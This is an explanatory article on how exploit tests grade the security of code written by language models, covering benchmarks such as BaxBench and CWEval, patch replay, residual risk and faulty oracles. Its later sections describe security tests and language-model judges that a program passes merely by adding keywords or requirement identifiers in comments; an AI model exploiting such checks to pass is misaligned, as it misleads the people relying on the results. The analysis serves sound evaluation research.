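# What passing exploit tests shows about the security of code written by AI models

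## How code written by models is tested by attack

Exploit testing measures a program's security by running prepared attacks against it and recording whether any of them has a harmful effect. In recent years, researchers have used it to grade software written by large language models, both new programs and patches for old ones. They usually label a program "secure" if it survives every attack. How reliable that label is depends on which attacks they ran and what they checked for afterwards.

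### Flaws, attacks and verdicts

A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker can use to do harm. *Vulnerabilities* (2022), a page of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), includes harm to confidentiality, integrity or availability in its definition, which means that someone reads data they should not see, alters it, or makes the service unavailable. MITRE's *CWE Glossary* defines a *weakness* more loosely, as a condition that could contribute to a vulnerability "under certain circumstances". A program can contain a weakness that no attacker can reach.

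MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered catalogue of types of flaw, or *weakness classes*. For example, CWE-22 is path traversal, in which a program builds a file name from a user's input and fails to keep the result inside the intended directory. Some classes are more general than others, so one mistake can belong to several. *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a shopping-list program that asks how many items the user wants and reserves memory for that many without checking the answer. This mistake counts as improper input validation (CWE-20), improper validation of a quantity (CWE-1284), and memory allocation with an excessive size (CWE-789). The number of weakness classes in a benchmark is therefore only a rough guide to how much it covers.

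A *CVE* identifier, by contrast, refers to one known vulnerability in particular versions of one product. For example, CVE-2022-1276 is a memory error in mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language. A *proof of concept* (PoC) is an input or script that triggers one such vulnerability, such as a malformed file that crashes an image library or a short program that calls a library function incorrectly.

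An *exploit test* runs a prepared attack on a program and checks for a harmful effect. A *functional test* checks that the program does what its specification requires in ordinary use. Both need an *oracle* to determine the result, such as a comparison with the expected output, a crash detector, a search for leaked data or a human judge. The *harness* is the scripts and container that build the program, start it and run the tests.

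Some oracles can't detect harm without an extra tool. For example, a C program that reads past the end of an array may keep running and print a normal answer. Testers therefore compile the program with a *sanitizer*, a tool that reports memory errors while the program runs. They then run the attack and count a report as a success.

Other harms are even harder to see in the output. *DUALGAUGE* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes two programs that receive the same hostile file path. Both return nothing and exit normally, but one tries to open the file and fails, while the other rejects the path without trying to open the file. Only a record of the execution shows the difference. In the paper's own benchmark, a language model reads the execution record, the code and the outcome the attack must not achieve, then judges whether the attack succeeded.

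### One task from start to verdict

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from ETH Zurich, UC Berkeley and the company LogicStar.ai, tests whether models can write backends, the server-side part of a web application. Backends suit testing by attack because they take requests from strangers. The benchmark has 28 scenarios, such as a login page, a shopping cart and a service that converts images. It pairs each scenario with 14 frameworks, the software toolkits developers use to build such servers, which makes 392 tasks. The frameworks span six programming languages.

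The simplest scenario is a calculator. The model receives a description of the application's interface in OpenAPI, a standard format for specifying the requests a server accepts and the responses it returns. The calculator has a single address, or endpoint, that takes an arithmetic expression as text and returns the result, or an error if the expression is invalid. The prompt also lists the software packages the model may use and the network port the server must listen on. The default prompt contains no reminder about security.

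Qwen2.5 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, wrote a very short program for the version of this task that uses FastAPI, a Python framework. The program passes the user's text to Python's built-in evaluator and returns the result. It does ordinary arithmetic correctly, but it also executes any other Python expression a user sends.

The harness puts the generated code in a Docker container, an isolated environment with its own file system, and starts the server. Functional tests then send valid and invalid requests and compare the responses with the specification. Vero and colleagues wrote these tests by hand and checked them on solutions that people had reviewed. Because the tests use only the server's endpoints, the same suite works for a calculator written in Python, Go or Rust.

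The harness then runs the attacks. One test for the calculator submits code in place of an expression to try to run a command on the server. It tries versions in several programming languages because it has no information about which one the model used. After each attempt, it checks whether the reply contains the command's output and whether the container has a file that the command would have created. Qwen's program returned the output in its reply, and the harness recorded code injection (CWE-94). The scenario also lists two other weakness classes, uncontrolled use of resources and poor handling of exceptional conditions.

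When the prompt included specific security hints, the same model wrote a considerably longer calculator that parses the expression first and permits only a fixed set of arithmetic operations. Across models and frameworks, secure calculators needed about 15% more tokens (the chunks of text that models process) than exploitable ones, compared with an average of about 6% for all scenarios. The incentive to write the shorter, exploitable version is therefore unusually strong here.

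For some scenarios, the BaxBench harness inspects the data an application leaves behind as well as attacking it from outside. For example, it scans every table in the application's database for passwords in readable form. An outsider could not normally do this, but anyone who stole the database could read those passwords. The prompt for these scenarios tells the model where to put the database so that the harness can find it.

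To create the attacks, the researchers first listed exploits they suspected might work. They extended the list by reading sample solutions from GPT-4o and human programmers, and by running a commercial code scanner on those solutions. Each scenario has attacks for an average of 3.3 of the benchmark's 13 weakness classes.

Vero and colleagues write that a single successful attack "guarantees that the backend is insecure". They do not claim that a program is guaranteed to be secure if every attack fails. They describe their method as giving an upper bound on security, meaning that the true share of secure programs can be lower than the measured share but not higher.

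### What can happen to a program

A generated program can end up in one of four places.

| Outcome | Functional tests | Exploit tests |
|---|---|---|
| Does not build or start | Cannot run | Cannot run |
| Runs but does not meet the specification | At least one fails | Say little either way |
| Works but is exploitable | All pass | At least one attack succeeds |
| Joint pass | All pass | No attack succeeds |

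The second row shows why both kinds of test have to run on the same program. Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) point out in *CWEVAL* that a model could avoid every vulnerability by submitting an empty function, which would be secure but useless. A server that never starts also looks safe, because no request reaches it.

This happens often enough to distort security rates. *SoK* (Patir, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, ran a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on BaxBench, with one attempt per task. By its percentages, about 50 of the 392 applications passed the functional tests, and about 15 of those, or 3.8% of all applications, also withstood the attacks. Counting every application as secure unless an attack succeeded could have given a security rate as high as 91%, so the survey reports no standalone security rate.

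Researchers instead report a pair of figures. In BaxBench, pass@1 is the share of generated programs that pass all functional tests, and sec_pass@1 is the share that pass all functional tests while no attack succeeds. Other papers call the second figure func-sec@1 or secure-pass@1. The more general versions concern several attempts at once. Suppose a model writes *n* programs for a task and *c* of them work. Then

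pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

averaged over all tasks, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k programs drawn at random are all failures, so pass@k is the chance that at least one of them works. Putting the number of joint passes in place of *c* gives the joint version.

In a made-up task with ten programs, six work and three of those also resist the attacks. Pass@1 is then 60%, the joint figure is 30%, and half of the working programs are exploitable. With five attempts the joint figure rises to about 92%, which is the chance that at least one of the five both works and resists the attacks. A developer without the exploit tests would still have to work out which one it is.

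Measuring security and functionality on separate sets of tasks does not solve the problem, though this was common practice for some years. Peng and colleagues tested a version of CodeLlama, an open model from Meta, that other researchers had trained further to write secure code. In the original evaluation, which used one benchmark for security and another for functionality, the training had made the code much more secure without reducing its functionality. On tasks that test both at once, the share of programs that worked fell from 31% to 15%, and the share that both worked and were secure fell from 14% to 7%. Among working programs, the secure share barely changed, from roughly 45% to 48%. Peng and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to avoid security-sensitive operations. The original functionality benchmark could not reveal this because its puzzles rarely require such operations.

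### From matching patterns to running attacks

Early studies inspected code for weaknesses but did not attack it. In 2021, Pearce and colleagues examined GitHub Copilot, the first widely known AI programming assistant. They wrote 89 incomplete programs in which a careless completion would introduce a known weakness, and asked Copilot for up to 25 completions of each. They checked the resulting 1,689 programs with CodeQL, a tool that searches source code for patterns defined by rules, and by hand where CodeQL could not be used. About 40% were vulnerable. They deliberately did not assess whether the programs worked or whether anyone could exploit the flaws, since exploitability depends on assumptions about the attacker.

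Checking code with pattern rules was a reasonable start and established that there was a problem, but these rules check how code looks, and programmers and models can write the same thing in many ways. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with a function that should redirect users only to addresses within a given domain. The CodeQL rule for this weakness looks for a few ways of checking the address. It caught two insecure versions, missed two others that differed only slightly, and flagged a version that Peng and colleagues considered secure. They also reran the analyser associated with CyberSecEval, a benchmark from Meta, on 1,916 supposedly vulnerable samples. It still flagged only 562, largely because it handled incomplete snippets poorly.

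Their own benchmark, CWEval, appeared in January 2025 and evaluates code by how it behaves when run. Its 119 tasks span five languages and cover 31 classes of weakness. Depending on the weakness, the security test checks the returned value, sets a time limit (for attacks that make a program hang) or uses a sanitizer. Each task comes with a secure reference solution and at least one insecure one. The insecure solution must pass the functional tests and fail a security test, which shows that the test can detect at least one form of the flaw. The secure solution shows that it is possible to pass both kinds of test. BaxBench followed a month later and tests whole applications instead of single functions.

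In their survey, Patir and colleagues describe the change as a move from measuring the checker to measuring the code. That slightly overstates it, since the verdict of an exploit test still depends on which attack somebody chose to run. The main gain is that a successful attack demonstrates an actual harmful effect. The change is far from complete, as most of the benchmarks in the survey still rely on static checks of single functions.

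### Checking a patch

Testers also use this method to check how well models repair known vulnerabilities in existing programs. The model typically receives the source code and a description of the bug, and often a sanitizer report and the PoC. After the model patches the program, testers replay the original PoC against it.

Earlier studies often scored patches by their textual resemblance to the developer's own fix. As *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) points out, resemblance does not establish that the vulnerability is gone. Replaying the attack tests this more directly. In *VulnRepairEval* (2025), a repair counts only if the original PoC no longer works. (The vocabulary varies here. Some papers say "proof of vulnerability", or PoV, for what others call a PoC, while *VulnRepairEval* reserves PoV for a minimal trigger and PoC for a working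 exploit.)

*PATCHEVAL* (2025) first runs the security test on the unpatched program to confirm that the vulnerability is there. The harness then applies the model's patch, runs the same test again, and runs unit tests to check whether the patch broke anything. Without the first run, a proof-of-concept exploit that never worked in the test environment would make every patch look like a success.

Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, use a longer procedure on 112 historical bugs from 84 open-source projects in C/C++, Go and Rust. After the model has finished, the harness does the following:

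1. It rebuilds the project with the patch applied.
2. It runs each PoC ten times, because some bugs depend on timing and do not show up on every run. Only a crash that belongs to the vulnerability counts against the patch; an ordinary error message about invalid input does not.
3. It runs the project's existing regression tests, which check that old features still work.
4. It adds the test that the project's developers wrote when they fixed the bug themselves, and runs the suite again.

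The last step is included because developers often test inputs close to the one that caused the crash, and a patch can stop the crash while mishandling those similar inputs. Le and colleagues call passing the PoC replay a necessary but insufficient condition for a correct patch. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *PatchBench* that many evaluations have nevertheless relied on it alone.

A failed attack is easier to interpret when testing a patch than when testing new code. Patch testers know that a vulnerability exists and have an attack that worked on the old version, so if the attack stops working, the patch is the likely reason. Testers of a new program start from a list of possible flaws, and an attack may fail only because the program never had the flaw it targeted.

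## What a successful exploit shows and what a failed one leaves open

Calling a program secure has no definite meaning until someone states which attacks count. A *threat model* does this by listing assumptions about who the attackers are, what they can reach and what counts as harm. A program is secure under a threat model if no attack the model allows causes any of the listed harms.

A test suite T contains some of the attacks in A, usually very few. One successful attack in T refutes the claim, because the claim covers every attack in A. If every attack in T fails, that does not prove the claim, because attacks that nobody ran could succeed. In the calculator task from BaxBench, T consists of several attempts to run a command, while A includes every text that a stranger could send to the server.

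Edsger Dijkstra (1970) wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". This followed from his argument about a multiplication circuit in a computer at his university. The circuit multiplied two 27-digit binary numbers, so it had 2^54 possible inputs, and trying them all at some tens of microseconds each would have taken more than 10,000 years. The circuit would perform only a tiny fraction of those multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody could know in advance which ones, so all of them had to be right. Testing a sample might miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that a convincing demonstration of correctness has to draw on a mechanism's internal structure rather than treat it as a black box.

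The newsletter essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that tests can show the absence of bugs in one case, when a function accepts only finitely many inputs and a tester runs all of them. This seldom helps with security, because even a 20-character text field with 95 printable characters to choose from has more than 10^39 possible contents, and an attacker can also send several requests in a row.

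*Towards a Science of Trust* (2015) compares security testing to the testing of theories in physics. It adapts a remark by Richard Feynman to describe a system that has withstood every test as "simply not proved insecure", since researchers may later refine the security model or try new attacks. In *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening*, Böhme (2024) goes further and argues that people must assume any sufficiently large system has exploitable flaws. He cites that year's Pwn2Own hacking contest, where one participant broke into Chrome, Firefox, Safari and Edge despite decades of research on defence. He advises treating each new exploit as a counterexample and using it to improve both the program and the method that missed the flaw. His argument concerns large systems. A program as small as the stricter of Qwen's two calculators may well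 have no flaws, but passing the tests does not prove that it has none.

### From "all tests passed" to "secure"

Suppose a generated program passes its functional tests and no exploit test succeeds. To conclude that attackers cannot harm it in use, a reader needs five premises:

1. The attacks ran as intended. If the server never started, or rejected the requests for an unrelated reason such as a missing login, the run is *inconclusive*.
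2. The oracle would have seen the harm. An oracle that waits for a crash will miss an attack that quietly reads past the end of an array.
3. T represents A. The attacks that nobody ran, such as the same attack in another encoding or an attack on a weakness class outside the suite, would fail too.
4. A is the right threat model. As Böhme recounts, the seL4 operating-system kernel already had a formal proof of confidentiality when Spectre appeared, an attack that infers secrets from small differences in execution time.
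5. The test environment matches deployment. The program will meet its attackers with the same configuration, libraries and surrounding services that it had in the test container.

If premises 1 and 2 hold, no attack in T works on the program in its container. Premise 3 extends that result to the rest of A. Premises 4 and 5 extend it to the attackers and machines the program will encounter in practice.

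Adding tests helps mainly with premise 3. A suite ten times as large will still miss data leaks if its oracle cannot detect them, or attacks by malicious users with accounts if the threat model leaves those users out. The results don't reveal these gaps, because when the oracle misses successful attacks, a vulnerable program gets the same record of failed attacks as a secure one.

Outside evidence can support some of the premises. Running an attack on the unpatched program first, as *PATCHEVAL* does, supports premises 1 and 2 for that attack, but gives no evidence about whether another attack on the same flaw would succeed.

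### What a success demonstrates

Concluding that a program is insecure also requires assumptions. The attack must have done what its author claims, the oracle must not have raised a false alarm, the threat model must allow the attack, and the environment must resemble deployment. But the conclusion does not require assuming that T represents A, and this difference explains the asymmetry.

An exploit can run without demonstrating a vulnerability, for example by calling the vulnerable function without meeting the conditions that trigger the flaw. In *PoCo*, Andersson, Bobadilla and colleagues (2026) had language models write proofs of concept (PoCs) for 23 vulnerabilities that auditors had found in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. In 50 runs the model produced a PoC that compiled and executed, but only 32 of those PoCs were correct. The researchers judged correctness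 using the fixes that the contracts' developers had written.

A correct PoC may still show less than a break-in. Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026), in *Antiproof*, describe a system that searches open-source projects for vulnerabilities and uses language models to write executable proofs of what it finds. They distinguish two kinds of proof:

- A *proof of vulnerability* shows that a program violates a security property in isolation. A typical example is a sanitizer report from a small test program that calls one part of the project.
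- A *proof of exploitability* shows that an attacker gains a capability against a deployed system, such as running code, reading or writing files, bypassing a login or making the service unavailable.

A flaw can support the weaker proof but not the stronger one for several reasons. The test program may have privileges that no attacker has. The operating system may block the attack. Or the flaw may be too small to use on its own, such as a one-byte read past the end of a buffer.

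The exploitability oracles check the capability directly, without using information about the flaw behind it. To test for unauthorised file reading, for example, the oracle generates a random secret, stores it in a file on the target and accepts the proof only if the attacking program returns the secret, which is practically impossible to guess. For attacks meant to make the target send a network request on the attacker's behalf, the oracle accepts the proof only if the request comes from the target and not directly from the attacking program.

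Shakevsky and colleagues ran the system on 50 widely used projects. It flagged 17,574 candidates, produced 1,212 proofs of vulnerability and accepted 510 proofs of exploitability, so about 42% of the demonstrated flaws led to a demonstrated capability. That share ranged from 22 of 22 for kserve, which serves machine-learning models, to 3 of 180 for the operating system FreeBSD and none of 36 for the machine emulator QEMU.

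The other 702 flaws may still be exploitable. As the paper points out, a rejected proof shows only that that proof failed. An exploit may need to chain several vulnerabilities, a language model may refuse to write it, and some hardware is hard to emulate. The asymmetry therefore applies to exploitability too, because one working attack proves that a flaw is exploitable, while failed attempts don't rule it out.

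The same distinction applies to tests of newly generated code. CWEval's tests call single functions before any deployed system exists, so a success shows a flaw in isolation. BaxBench's attacks on a running server come much closer to showing a capability, but its database scan for readable passwords shows only a flaw. Developers have good reason to fix such flaws, but counting them does not measure how many ways an attacker could break in.

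### "Sound" and "complete"

Researchers often use the logic terms "sound" and "complete" to describe tests, but in opposite ways. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) call PoC replay and test suites "complete but not sound". This follows programming language theory, in which a check is sound if no program that passes it shows certain forbidden behaviours when run. Shakevsky and colleagues instead call an exploitability oracle sound if every proof it accepts demonstrates the capability and the test setting accurately models the system.

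These descriptions do not conflict, because the check in the repair paper is meant to show that a program is safe, while the check in *Antiproof* is meant to show that an attack works.

| | Claim: "this program is secure" | Claim: "this program is vulnerable" |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Every program that passes is secure | Every program that an accepted exploit condemns is vulnerable |
| Complete | Every secure program passes | The tests produce an exploit for every vulnerable program |
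| Exploit tests with an accurate oracle | Complete, not sound | Sound, not complete |

A *false pass* is a verdict of "secure" on code that is vulnerable or that nobody properly tested. A *false failure* is a test failure on code that meets the requirement. Exploit tests with an accurate oracle can produce false passes but not false failures, while tests with a faulty oracle can produce both.

### How much a pass is worth

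Passing exploit tests can be good evidence that a program is secure, though it proves little. In a hypothetical batch of 100 programs, 50 are vulnerable, and we assume that the tests never fail a secure program.

| | Tests that catch 60% of vulnerable programs | Tests that catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable programs caught | 30 | 45 |
| Vulnerable programs that pass | 20 | 5 |
| Secure programs that pass | 50 | 50 |
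| All passes | 70 | 55 |
| Vulnerable share of all passes | 29% | 9% |

Before testing, a program picked at random had a 50% chance of being vulnerable. If it passes, that chance falls to 29% with the weaker tests and 9% with the stronger ones. The measured security rates are 70% and 55%, while the true rate is 50%. Stronger tests lower the measured rate for the same programs, which is why Vero and colleagues treat BaxBench's measured rate as an upper bound.

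In general, if a fraction v of programs is vulnerable and the tests catch a fraction d of those, then

vulnerable share of passes = v(1 − d) / (v(1 − d) + 1 − v).

The share of passing programs that are vulnerable depends on the programs as well as on the tests. If 80 of the 100 programs had been vulnerable, 8 of them would have passed the stronger tests, along with the 20 secure programs. Vulnerable programs would then make up 29% of those that passed, the same share as with the weaker tests on average code. A pass therefore deserves less trust when the model usually writes vulnerable code than when it seldom does.

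More tests reduce the doubt only if they catch vulnerable programs that earlier tests missed. Suppose 70 programs pass the first suite and 20 of them are vulnerable. If a second suite catches 60% of those 20, then 8 vulnerable programs remain among 58 passes, or 14%. If it catches only programs that the first suite had already caught, 20 remain among 70, or 29%. Running the same suite again on the same programs usually catches nothing new.

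Even a small chance that each program is vulnerable also adds up when developers combine programs. If a system combines ten programs that passed the stronger tests, and their flaws are independent, the chance that at least one is vulnerable is about 61%. Dijkstra made the same calculation for correctness. If each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with a probability of roughly p^N. He therefore wanted very high confidence in each component.

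The weak point of the calculation is d, the test suite's detection rate. Testers can plant known flaws and count how many the suite finds, but this gives the detection rate only for the flaws they thought of planting. To measure it for the flaws that models actually introduce, they would need another way to find out which of the passing programs are vulnerable.

### What a run without failures can bound

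Engineers who measure reliability have another way to draw a number from tests that never fail. Suppose a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in ordinary use, and a tester draws n inputs at random from that same use. The chance that the program handles all of them correctly is (1 − p)^n. With p = 1% and n = 300,

0.99^300 ≈ 0.049.

If the true failure rate were 1% or more, 300 inputs in a row would pass less than 5% of the time. So 300 passes in a row bound the failure rate at 1% with 95% confidence. In general, n tests without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. Bounding the rate at one failure in a thousand takes about 3,000 such tests for 95% confidence, or about 4,600 for 99%.

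The probability that this particular program fails less than 1% of the time depends partly on what the tester believed beforehand, so the 95% is not that probability. *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures* (Miller, Morell and colleagues, 1992) gives formulas that combine the results of random tests with information about the inputs and prior assumptions about how likely the software is to fail. For example, if a tester begins by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the expected failure rate after 300 clean tests is 1 in 302.

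All of this assumes that the tester notices every failure. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992) showed in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment* that testers may not be able to reach the confidence they want in such a bound unless they make very strong assumptions about error detection, which are unlikely to hold in practice. If an oracle can never detect a certain kind of failure, more clean runs provide no further evidence that it is absent.

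The bound also assumes that the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs the program receives in use, and attackers violate this assumption. Ordinary users of the exploitable calculator that Qwen wrote for BaxBench type in sums, so three hundred requests drawn from their traffic would very likely contain no hostile code. The resulting bound would be correct for those users, but an attacker can send code in the first request, and the program will run it every time.

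Exploit tests look more like what attackers do, but they are not a random sample of anything. In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) explain that testers choose peculiar inputs to find failures but have to imitate daily use to gain confidence in daily performance. They analysed the common practice of dividing inputs into classes and trying a few from each, much as an exploit suite tries a few attacks per weakness class. They concluded that the success of a few such tests, "however clever, does not contribute to confidence in the program".

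This result is consistent with the example of the 100 programs, where a pass did add confidence, because the two rest on different information. Hamlet and Taylor ask how often a program will fail in operation, which cannot be estimated from a handful of hand-picked inputs. The 100-program calculation starts from a known detection rate, and without that rate we could not calculate how much confidence a pass adds.

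### Residual risk in fuzzing

Fuzzing comes closer to random sampling of hostile inputs. A *fuzzer* generates huge numbers of inputs, often by altering valid files at random, and checks for crashes. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) borrowed a method from ecology to estimate what a fuzzer has not yet found. Ecologists who sample insects in a forest can estimate how many species they have missed from the number they have seen only once. Böhme treats each path through a program as a species. The number of paths seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs, estimates the chance that the next input will take a new path.

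In one of Böhme's experiments, the fuzzer AFL ran on libjpeg-turbo, an image library, and found no crash. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After a day and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had occurred exactly once, and the chance was below 1 in a million. Because an input that caused a first crash would also count as taking a new path, the same figure is an upper bound on the *residual risk*, the probability that the next input reveals a vulnerability. Böhme argues from this that testing can show the absence of bugs with a measurable likelihood.

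This guarantee is limited. A chance of 1 in a million per input still meant a new path about every 15 minutes. The estimate also covers only inputs that this fuzzer can generate from its starting files and its ways of altering them. That may exclude an attack that needs a valid login followed by three requests in the right order.

The estimates can also err in both directions. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) found that the ecological estimator often puts the risk far too high, partly because a single run that reaches a new region of the program adds many new pieces of code at once. The paper's own estimator had a median error one fifth as large. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for purely random fuzzers put the risk far too low when the fuzzer learns from earlier inputs, as human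 attackers also do, because its chance of finding a given bug rises as it learns. An engineer who relies on these estimators may end a campaign that would need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk.

*An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that when a fuzzer runs for 300 hours and finds nothing, this is little or no evidence about the vulnerabilities that remain. Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by taking two catches and counting the fish that appear in both. This method is hard to apply to vulnerabilities because it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause, and because two searches are not independent.

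This objection does little to weaken Böhme's narrower result, since he estimates the chance that a fuzzer's next input finds something, not the number of vulnerabilities in the program. The objection matters more for judging security, because a program can have a very low residual risk under fuzzing and still contain a flaw that an attacker would notice by reading the source code.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

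In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) looked for a security measure comparable to failure rates in reliability. Their main proposal was to use the attacker's effort in place of time, because a system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, however weak it is. Effort covers the attacker's money, time, skill and experience, including anything learned beforehand on another copy of the system. One could then express a system's security as the probability that it withstands an attack of a given effort.

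Littlewood and colleagues called the work tentative and left open how to measure effort. They recommended starting with systems that have modest security requirements, because only those would suffer enough breaches to study. A fixed exploit suite represents little effort because it runs the same prepared attacks against every program, and nobody studies each program first.

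## When a pass or a failure comes from the test itself

A failed attack is evidence about a program only if the attack ran as intended and the oracle could have detected the harm. Researchers who checked both conditions in 2026 found many cases where one was not met. Some programs passed because they were never attacked or because the test checked the wrong thing. Others failed for reasons that had little to do with their quality, often because a test relied on a detail the task description never mentioned. Either kind of error can change a benchmark's result.

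### Attacks that never reached the program

*Last Secure Code Benchmark* (LSCBench; Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) derived 762 candidate coding tasks from real vulnerabilities. Each task removes part of a project's source code and describes what the missing part should do. The researchers ran every task with a dummy agent that changed nothing, which should fail both the functional and the security tests. On eight tasks it did not fail both, mostly because the project's service could not start without the missing code. The security tests then passed because the exploits had no running service to attack. The researchers discarded the scenarios that these tasks came from.

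Real attempts can also fail the functional tests but pass the security tests. This happened in 40 of the 2,700 attempts when six models each tried the 450 tasks of the finished benchmark. Wu and colleagues give these attempts no credit, because the result does not show whether the program has the right defence or blocks the attacks only because it is broken.

Sometimes programs fail because of a bug in the test harness. In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) gave a coding agent a set of security requirements and had it write 59 Python programs for tasks from DUALGAUGE, the benchmark by Patir and colleagues in which a language model judges the security tests. The component that runs the programs inserted an import line above a statement that Python requires at the top of a file, so 22 of the 59 programs failed to start.

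Even so, 44 of the 59 programs passed every security test and only 15 failed any, so at least seven that never started must have passed them all. After Farinha fixed the bug, the number that passed all security tests rose only from 44 to 46, while joint passes rose from 11 to 18. The security score alone could not show that more than a third of the programs had never started.

An attack can also fail because the test is faulty. *Generating Proof-of-Vulnerability Tests to Help Enhance the Security of Complex Software* (2026) examines 33 tests that an earlier method had generated with a language model to demonstrate known vulnerabilities. Sixteen compiled, but 11 of those failed to demonstrate the vulnerability. Four did not call the application's specified entry points, two stopped before they reached the vulnerable function, and five did not produce the behaviour that triggers the flaw. A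 harness that counts every failed attack as a successful defence would record 11 defences here, even though the code was vulnerable.

A program that runs but refuses all input will withstand every attack. Functional tests should catch this, but only if they send ordinary requests through the same part of the program that the attack targets. Yu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A.S.E 2.0*, checked for this problem when they built CASE-Bench, a benchmark of 145 coding tasks. They wrote an implementation of each task that denies everything, and had to strengthen the functional tests for six tasks before the tests rejected all 145 implementations. Wu and colleagues guard against this by requiring functional and exploit tests to reach the program through the same interface, so a program that closes off the attacked route also loses its functional score.

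### Tests that read the code

Most of LSCBench's scenarios come from CVE-Factory, a collection of reproducible vulnerabilities that includes ready-made tests. Five security experts reviewed those tests and found them unfit for grading. Many security tests searched the patched file for a keyword or the wording of an error message, or checked that a package name appeared in a list of modules. Some never loaded the project. A model could leave the vulnerability in place and pass such a test by adding a comment with the right words, and in one case a single comment line was enough.

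These tests check how code looks, so they have the same weakness as the pattern rules used in early studies of Copilot. They can mislead more easily, though, because a reader who hears that a program "passed its security tests" will assume that somebody ran the program.

A test that runs the program can still give the wrong result if it checks a poor substitute for the harm. Wu and colleagues looked at the scoring code of several other benchmarks. In SALLM, a benchmark for Python, one test of file deletion checks for a particular error message but not whether the protected file still exists, so a program could delete the file, print the message and pass. A test in SusVibes, which is also for Python, checks whether the code calls a particular defensive function, so a program that uses a different but equally good defence could fail. In CWEval, by contrast, a path-traversal test creates real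 files, runs the program and checks what content it returns.

### Language models as judges

A language model used as a judge can make the same mistake as a text-matching test, because it reads the code as well as the record of the run. On two tasks in Farinha's experiment, the code did not run under the test, but the judge, GPT-4o, read the code and marked every security test as passed. In two other verdicts, out of 371, its stated reason for a pass was that the agent had written a security requirement's identifier in a comment.

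Another task asked for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers and returns an error when the input would make it loop endlessly. One security test requests the number at position 10^15. The program written with the security requirements had an upper limit and rejected the request in 190 milliseconds, while the one written without them had no limit and ran until the harness stopped it after 60 seconds. GPT-4o judged that both programs passed. An oracle with a ten-second limit would have passed the first and failed the second.

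To measure how often such judges err, Patir and colleagues labelled 307 test results by hand, about half from security tests, and compared the labels with the verdicts of three models. GPT-5 nano, their default judge, had a precision of 0.906 and a recall of 0.885, so about 9% of the results it passed should have failed, and it failed about 12% of the results that should have passed. Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, was stricter. About 6% of its passes were wrong, but it failed about 15% of the results that should have passed. Agreement with the human labels was weakest for code injection and SQL injection, although the sample had only five or six cases of each.

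Error rates like these matter little when researchers compare models over hundreds of tasks. Patir and colleagues simulated the errors and found that the ranking of models hardly changed. The errors matter more to a developer who wants to know whether one particular program is safe.

For some flaws, language-model judges are the only practical option. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a benchmark that runs attacks when the result is unambiguous, as with SQL injection or memory errors. For weak cryptography, hard-coded secrets and information disclosure, it has several language models vote. Voting corrects a mistake made by only one judge, but not one that most of them share.

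In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) use one model, GPT-5.4 nano, first to look for candidate vulnerabilities and then to write attacks to confirm them. Their system repeats each step five times and takes the majority result. It confirmed every candidate in two classes of vulnerability that involve weak random numbers (15 of 15 and 14 of 14). They warn that the model may have just repeated its earlier judgment. Five runs of the same model have the same blind spots, so the researchers suggest using a different model for the second step or having people check a sample.

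### Why a verdict needs three values

If a test can only report "secure" or "exploited", it has to give one of those verdicts even when a run breaks down. Counting such a run as secure produces a false pass if the program is vulnerable, and counting it as exploited records an attack that never happened. A third verdict, *inconclusive*, separates these runs from the ones in which the program blocked the attack.

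Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Code*, use this scheme to test network software written by 15 models, including programs that look up internet addresses (DNS resolvers) and firewalls. An attack succeeds if the attacker's data appears in the program's output. It is blocked if the program handles the forged message correctly. If, for example, the reply contains neither the attacker's data nor the genuine data, the run is inconclusive. Their attack success rate is

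s / (s + b),

where s is the number of successful attacks and b the number of blocked ones. The formula leaves out the u inconclusive runs, which amounts to assuming that they would have divided between success and failure in the same proportion as the rest. Without that assumption, the share of attacks that would have succeeded lies somewhere between s / (s + b + u) and (s + u) / (s + b + u).

Pourleyli and colleagues tested 394 candidate vulnerabilities in Python files. They confirmed 120, found partial evidence for 20, failed to trigger 208 and could not reliably evaluate 46. The confirmed share depends on how those 46 are counted. It is 30% of all candidates, 34% if the 46 are excluded, and 42% if all of them would have been confirmed in a working environment. They also stress that a vulnerability they did not trigger may still exist, so even the highest figure covers only what these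 particular attacks could have shown.

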